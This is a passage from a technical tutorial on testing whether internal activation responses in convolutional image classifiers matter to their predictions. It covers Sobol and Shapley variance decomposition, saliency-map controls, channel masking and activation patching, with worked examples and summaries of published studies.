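A hard-edged patch adds four straight lines to the image, and edge filters respond to them just as they did in the toy network. Whether this response can be separated from the response to the missing content depends on the layer. In VGG-16's second pooling layer, the receptive field is 16 pixels wide, so a 32-pixel patch on the grid above contains the whole receptive field of each entry in a 4 by 4 block, and the patch's edges can't affect those entries. By the seventh convolutional layer, the receptive field is 40 pixels wide, so from there on every entry that the patch can affect also has an edge of the patch in its receptive field.

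In early layers, if a whole-image map for a single patch position shows the changes forming a ring along the patch's outline, the patch's edges caused most of them. In deeper layers, the simplest test is to repeat the patch map with a soft-edged patch like the one in the mouse study. If the response largely disappears, it came mostly from the edges, provided the soft patch hides about as much of the content as the hard one.

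Another control is to put the same patch on a plain image of a different colour. The plain image has no content to hide, so any response comes from the patch's own colour and edges. If a patch over a dog's face changes a layer by 5 and the same patch on a plain image changes it by 4, the face may have little to do with the response. Subtracting 4 from 5 wouldn't isolate the face's effect, because effects don't simply add up through ReLU and pooling, but a ratio that close to 1 is reason enough to try another patch.

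## Tracing a response to channels and testing whether it matters

A response map shows where in an image a layer responds, but not which channels produce the response or whether the prediction depends on it. Ranking the channels by their mean difference is a simple start, but it covers only one transformation at a time. A photograph taken at dusk from a moving car is both dark and blurred, and a channel may be robust to each change alone but not to both together.

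### Dividing a response among several transformations

One way to study combined transformations is to apply them in random combinations, record an activation each time, and calculate how much of the activation's variance comes from each transformation. Sobol indices and Shapley values both measure this, but they treat interactions between transformations differently.

Suppose a channel can recognise an object by either its texture or its colour. Blurring removes the texture and greyscale conversion removes the colour. The channel's activations are:

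| | In colour | In greyscale |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 16 | 14 |
| Blurred | 18 | 0 |

Testing each transformation separately would show activation changes of only 2, but applying both together reduces the activation to zero. If the four combinations are equally likely, the mean activation is 12 and the variance is $(4^2+6^2+2^2+12^2)/4 = 50$.

The average activation is 15 without blur and 9 with it, and the variance of these two averages is 9. For greyscale, the averages are 17 and 7, with a variance of 25. The remaining variance of 16 comes from the interaction between blur and greyscale.

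The first-order Sobol index of transformation $i$ counts only its separate effect, while the total index also includes every interaction that involves it:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[a \mid t_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(a)}, \qquad S_i^{T} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[a \mid t_{\text{others}}]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(a)}.$$

Here $a$ is the activation, $t_i$ is the setting of transformation $i$, and $t_{\text{others}}$ contains the settings of all the others. A transformation's Shapley value is the extra variance it explains when added to those before it, averaged over every order of adding them. Blur explains 9 when it comes first and 50 − 25 = 25 when it comes after greyscale, so its Shapley value is 17, or 0.34 of the variance.

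| Measure | Blur | Greyscale | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Sobol index | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.32 |
| Shapley value | 0.34 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

The first-order indices leave out the interaction, and the total indices count it twice. Shapley values divide it among the settings, so they always add up to the full variance. They also remain valid when the settings depend on one another, whereas the standard Sobol formulas assume independence.

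All three measures depend on how strongly and how often the experimenter applies each transformation. They are also proportions, so two channels can have the same values even if one's activations are a thousand times smaller than the other's.

### Twelve transformations in three networks

*Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets, 2025) applied this approach to AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, all trained on ImageNet. One set of transformations consisted of erasing a rectangle, sharpening, rolling (a circular shift of up to a fifth of the image), greyscale conversion and Gaussian blur. The other consisted of changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, mirroring, rotation by up to 10 degrees, and blurring a small ellipse.

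For the Sobol indices, they applied every transformation in a set in random order, and at random strength where the strength was adjustable. For the Shapley values, they left some transformations out at random. They also treated the image's class, the order of the transformations, and whether the image came from the training or validation data as variables. Estimating the Shapley values took about 0.5 million to 5.2 million samples for each network and set of transformations.

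They also measured accuracy under each transformation alone:

| Transformation | AlexNet | VGG11 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 68.9% | 69.7% |
| Hue | 33.9% | 51.6% | 55.3% |
| Greyscale | 34.0% | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| Erased rectangle | 39.7% | 58.7% | 57.1% |
| Sharpening | 55.9% | 68.6% | 69.4% |
| Mirroring | 56.2% | 68.8% | 69.6% |

Sharpening and mirroring both left accuracy almost unchanged. The convolutional layers had low sensitivity to sharpening, but the Shapley values for mirroring formed clear spatial patterns. Part of the response to mirroring probably came from features moving to the opposite side of the feature map, since the analysis treats each entry in the map as a fixed position.

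Closer to the output, the transformations generally explained less of the variance and the image's class explained more. The sensitivity maps for different transformations also grew more alike. A linear classifier could easily identify a map's transformation in the first recorded layer, but this became harder with depth. Erasing stayed recognisable deepest into the network.

Some deep channels went against this trend. Channel 301 in AlexNet's third convolutional layer was sensitive to greyscale and saturation, channel 462 at VGG11's last pooling step was sensitive to erasing, and channel 193 in the third of ResNet18's four stages was sensitive to rolling and local blur. Kharyuk and colleagues found that sensitivity sometimes increased with depth.

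An increase in a transformation's share of the variance doesn't necessarily mean a larger response. If a transformation accounts for 2 units of variance out of 10 in one layer and 1 out of 2 in the next, its share rises from 20% to 50% while its contribution halves. Kharyuk and colleagues also found no connection between the units most sensitive to a single transformation and those with the highest variance. It is therefore best to report the variance as well as the shares.

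#### Masking the sensitive activations

Kharyuk and colleagues tested the sensitivity values by using them to build masks that altered activations in the convolutional layers. Some masks multiplied each activation by its sensitivity value, or by one minus that value. Others multiplied the most sensitive 10% to 50% of entries by 0, 0.5 or 1.5.

The main result is a set of correlations, not a loss of accuracy. The researchers measured accuracy with each mask applied, on both ordinary and transformed images, then calculated how closely the two resulting rankings of the masks agreed. They expected the least agreement when the mask and the input involved the same transformation, for example when the network received greyscale images with its greyscale-sensitive activations masked.

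This often happened with Shapley values and first-order Sobol indices, most clearly for blur, greyscale, erasing and hue. But mirrored images gave correlations close to 1 with every mask, as did greyscale images in ResNet18 with Shapley masks. The colour changes were also hard to tell apart. Total Sobol indices mostly did not show this pattern. The test gives some support to the sensitivity values but does not show how much a prediction depends on the masked activations. Random masks of the same size would have been a useful comparison.

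In a second test, Kharyuk and colleagues erased part of each image, multiplied the most sensitive tenth of AlexNet's activations by 1.5, and compared the network's top five predictions with the five classes most sensitive to erasing. According to the first-order indices for AlexNet's final layer, those classes were screen, television, monitor, lighter and pedestal, most of which are rectangular. The average Jaccard index (the number of shared classes divided by the number of distinct classes in both lists) was 0.137. Two lists of five that share one class have an index of 0.111, so typically about one class matched. For erasing in VGG11 and ResNet18, the index never exceeded 0.006.

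### Why a large response may not affect the prediction

For small changes, the effect on a class's logit $z$ is approximately

$$\Delta z \approx \sum_j \frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}\,\Delta a_j,$$

where $\Delta a_j$ is the change in activation $j$ and the derivative is the logit's slope with respect to that activation. A change of 5 with a slope of 0.01 moves the logit by about 0.05, while a change of 0.5 with a slope of 2 moves it by about 1. Ranking channels by the size of their response alone would put them in the wrong order.

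When the slope is close to zero, the later layers pass on almost none of the response. The final layer's null space, described earlier, is an extreme case, but even features that affect the logits may hardly affect the confidence. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) points out that the highest softmax probability is a single number, so small feature changes affect it only along its gradient. In the transformer ViT-B/16, which has 768 features, that leaves 767 directions in which a small change has no first-order effect. The same reasoning applies to convolutional classifiers, though a large change in one of those directions can still alter the confidence.

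Responses can also cancel, as when two channels rise together but have opposite weights for a class. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) found indirect evidence of cancellation in four convolutional networks. Shu converted deep channels back into images and combined the images using the classifier's weights for the predicted class. The positively weighted channels and the negatively weighted channels each reproduced both the object and the background. Adding the two groups concentrated the result on the object, which suggests that much of the background cancelled. The same test on ViT-B/16 did not show this. Because the evidence comes from reconstructed images, it doesn't show how much of the response to a particular transformation cancels in the logits.

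Pooling can also remove a response, as in the toy network's shift to the left, and so can averaging a whole feature map.

#### Activity and influence

In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) tested whether a unit's activity is a good guide to its importance. They defined influence as the slope of a chosen output with respect to a unit, averaged over a set of images. For five ImageNet classes, they kept only the most influential of the 4,096 units in VGG16's first fully connected layer and set the rest to zero. They then repeated the experiment with the most active units.

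The complete network recognised an average of 46% of the images in each class. Keeping only units chosen by influence raised this to 81%, while keeping only units chosen by activity raised it to 57%. For chainsaws, the three figures were 14%, 71% and 21%. Leino and colleagues tried many numbers of units and reported the best result, so the gains over the complete network may be somewhat overstated. The gap between influence and activity was largest when they kept few units. About 1% of the units, chosen by influence, could match the original network, while the same number chosen by activity recognised no images. The experiment ranked units by their activity on ordinary images, not by their response to a transformation, but the same slopes determine whether such a response matters.

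### The checks in order

Suppose a channel has a mean difference of 0.4 when images are rotated by 10 degrees. Quick comparisons can show whether this difference is worth investigating before anyone alters the network.

1. Shuffle the image pairs, as in the baseline for centered kernel alignment, so that each original has the rotated copy of a different image as its partner. If shuffled pairs also differ by 0.4, the channel's activations after rotation are no closer to the original than to those of another image.
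2. Apply a generic change that alters the pixels by the same amount, such as the random noise described earlier or a more natural blur. If the blur also produces 0.4, the channel isn't responding to rotation in particular. For a patch map, the equivalent control is the same patch placed elsewhere.
3. Repeat the measurement in several copies of the network with random weights. Their channels don't correspond to those of the trained network, so the fair comparison is between whole distributions. If the most responsive channels in the random copies also reach 0.4, training may have had little to do with the response.
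4. Use new images, and networks trained from different random seeds. Channel 12 in one network has no particular counterpart in another, so compare layer profiles or maps that combine all the channels. A result from a single pretrained network may be specific to that network.
5. Replace or mask the responding activations and measure the logits. Only this last check tests whether the response affects the prediction.

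The second and fifth checks work well together. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a second network to split activations into simpler features. It blurs the image region where a feature is most active and, as a control, a randomly chosen region. Blurring can affect the prediction through many features at once. The paper also suppresses the feature directly, which tests that feature's own contribution.

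### Eight saliency methods on chest X-rays

Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a prediction, show why such controls are needed. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight common methods on networks that detect pneumonia or pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and all eight failed at least one test.

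The first test measured how well each map matched the abnormal area marked on the X-ray, on a scale where 1 is perfect. One baseline used the same average mask for every X-ray. Another was a network trained specifically to locate the abnormality.

The second test replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. A method failed if its maps from the original and fully randomised networks were more similar to each other than the maps of two randomly chosen images. The remaining tests compared maps from two separately trained copies of the same network, and from two different architectures. All these similarities are SSIM values.

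| Result | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Match with abnormal area, best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Match with abnormal area, average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Match with abnormal area, network trained to locate it | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| Methods that failed the random-weight test | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Similarity between retrained copies, worst to best method | 0.18 to 0.64 | 0.27 to 0.84 |

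XRAI, the method that located abnormalities best, failed the random-weight test on both diseases. It scores whole regions of the image, which may explain why its maps can look sensible even when the network has learned nothing. Guided backpropagation passed that test on both diseases but located abnormalities no better than the average mask.

The random-weight test applies to response maps too, but failing it means something different. A response map records measured changes in activations, so it correctly describes even an untrained network. But if the map looks much the same with random weights, it can't be evidence of what the network learned. The equivalent of the average mask is the average response map over many other images. A map that closely resembles this average may reflect only that photographers tend to put objects in the centre.

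Agreement with the radiologists' markings matters less for response maps. Arun and colleagues note that a chest tube can reveal a pneumothorax while lying mostly outside the marked area. If a network relied on the tube, a map showing a response there would be correct even if it scored poorly against the markings. Differences between retrained copies also need careful interpretation, because two networks can make similar predictions using different features. A response that disappears after retraining may be real in the original network, but it isn't a general property of the architecture.

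### Masking channels

Masking sets selected activations to zero, or scales them, and lets the rest of the network run as usual. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) searched a GoogLeNet layer of 528 channels for the smallest set that could preserve a prediction. They required the class's logit to be at least as high as in the complete network. In one example, 25 channels were enough. This doesn't show that those 25 were necessary, since a different set might have worked as well.

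Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, connected masking directly to paired activations. They gave each channel in the first stage of a ResNet-18 the score

$$\frac{\lVert a(x) - a(T(x))\rVert}{\lVert x - T(x)\rVert},$$

averaged over many images. The transformations were 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. They then kept either the more stable or the less stable half of the channels and set the other half to zero. For all 15 corruptions, accuracy fell less from clean to corrupted images when they kept the stable half.

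The two groups were the same size, so the number of missing channels can't explain the difference. However, Yang and colleagues trained a new final layer after masking, so the experiment shows which channels carry information that survives corruption, but not how much the original classifier used them. The team also found that stable features became scarcer with depth, whereas the invariance to small shifts described earlier grew.

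Masking channels may lower the logit simply because it removes part of the network, so the test needs a control that masks the same number of random channels. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) includes this control in its test of channels chosen because they support the prediction. Removing the chosen channels cut the insertion score of Grad-CAM maps to 39% of its original value in VGG16 and 43% in ResNet-50. Removing random channels left the scores of the tested methods at about 99.5% of their original values on average.

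Random channels can be a weak control because networks are so redundant. In one experiment, Shu ranked channels by how strongly their reconstructions concentrated on the tail of one Birman cat, then removed 70% of the channels for every test image of the breed. The probability of "Birman" was 0.61 when the most tail-focused channels were removed first, 0.88 when they were removed last, and 0.83 on average for 50 random orders. The ranking mattered, but the network still favoured the right breed after losing most of its channels. If masking a handful of responding channels has no effect, other channels may be supplying the same information.

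### Replacing activations

Zero can be an unusual value for a channel, so setting a channel to zero may disrupt later layers. Replacing the channel's values with those the network produced for another image avoids this. This is called activation patching, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that it can be applied to anything from a single neuron to a whole layer.

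With paired activations, the natural choice is to run the original image and insert the responding activations from its transformed copy. If $z(x)$ is the original logit, $z(T(x))$ the logit for the copy and $z_{\text{patched}}$ the logit after replacement, the share of the output change that the replacement reproduces is

$$W = \frac{z(x) - z_{\text{patched}}}{z(x) - z(T(x))}.$$

For example, if the logit is 10 for the original, 4 for the copy and 5.5 after replacement, $W$ is 4.5/6, or 0.75. $W$ can be below 0 or above 1, because the replaced activations may push the logit the wrong way or too far. The ratio is unreliable when the original and the copy have almost the same logit.

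Replacing a complete cut always gives $W = 1$, because the later layers receive exactly what they would receive for the copy. The test is therefore informative only when it replaces part of the layer, such as the most responsive tenth of the channels. Replacing a random tenth serves as the control. If the transformation is geometric, the inserted feature maps have to be aligned with the original image first. Otherwise the later layers receive some features in their old positions and others in their new ones.

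Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, used this measure to follow a visual cue through ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Their images contained misleading cues, such as a water background behind a land bird, and each had a matching copy without the cue. At every layer, they replaced only the activations at the cue's location. They also measured what share of the total difference between the two images lay at that location.

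In most cases, the difference had already spread beyond the cue's location in layers where replacing the activations at that location still removed much of the cue's effect on the prediction. Deeper in the network, the replacement no longer removed much of that effect. In ResNet-50, this change happened at a median of 61% of the way through the network for bird images and 66% for car images. Past that point, the network could still rely on a background even after the activations at the background's location had been replaced.

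In a response map from a deep layer, a bright spot over an object marks activations that changed, but the prediction may depend on information that has already moved elsewhere. Wang and Lu studied only cues whose removal lowered the logit by at least a set amount, so their figures don't describe cues that have little effect on it.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example of information moving between positions in a vision transformer trained to count objects. One image contained objects A and B, and the other contained only A. Copying the middle-layer activation at A's position from the first image into the second changed the count from 1 to 2. A was in both images, so the copied activation had picked up information about B.

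A replacement that has no effect is hard to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists several possible reasons: the inserted value may not fit its new surroundings, another part of the network may do the same job, or the behaviour may depend on many activations together. The blur and greyscale example has the last two problems. If separate channels detected texture and colour, and either was enough for the prediction, the prediction could change only if both were replaced. The book recommends combining replacement with masking and inserting unrelated activations as a control. If activations from a random image lower the logit just as much, the transformation's own response didn't cause the drop.

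### Four possible outcomes

The internal response and the change in output can each be large or small, which gives four cases. Judging their size requires a reference, such as shuffled pairs for the internal response and the top class's lead over the second class for the output.

Later layers can amplify a small internal response into a large change in the output. As shown earlier, though, if the output changes, the response in a complete cut can't be exactly zero. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) uses the mismatch between small internal changes and large output changes to look for adversarial examples, which are images altered to mislead a classifier. It applies mild transformations to an image and computes a score that rises when the prediction changes unusually far relative to the intermediate features. An ordinary image close to the boundary between two classes could also score highly.

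| Internal response | Output change | Likely explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The response drives the prediction, or it accompanies a change in other channels that does | Replace the responding channels, with random channels and unrelated activations as controls |
| Large | Small | Features moved without alignment; later layers ignored, cancelled or pooled away the response; other channels compensated; softmax hid a change in the logits | Check the alignment and the logits, then follow the response through the later layers and replace groups of channels together |
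| Small | Large | The mean diluted a local change; the recording missed a skip connection; later layers amplified the response; the image was already close to another class | Record a complete cut, check the max difference, and multiply each activation's change by the logit's slope |
| Small | Small | The layer is invariant; the transformation barely changed the image; the channel responds little to anything | Increase the strength of the transformation and compare with shuffled pairs and an equally large generic change |
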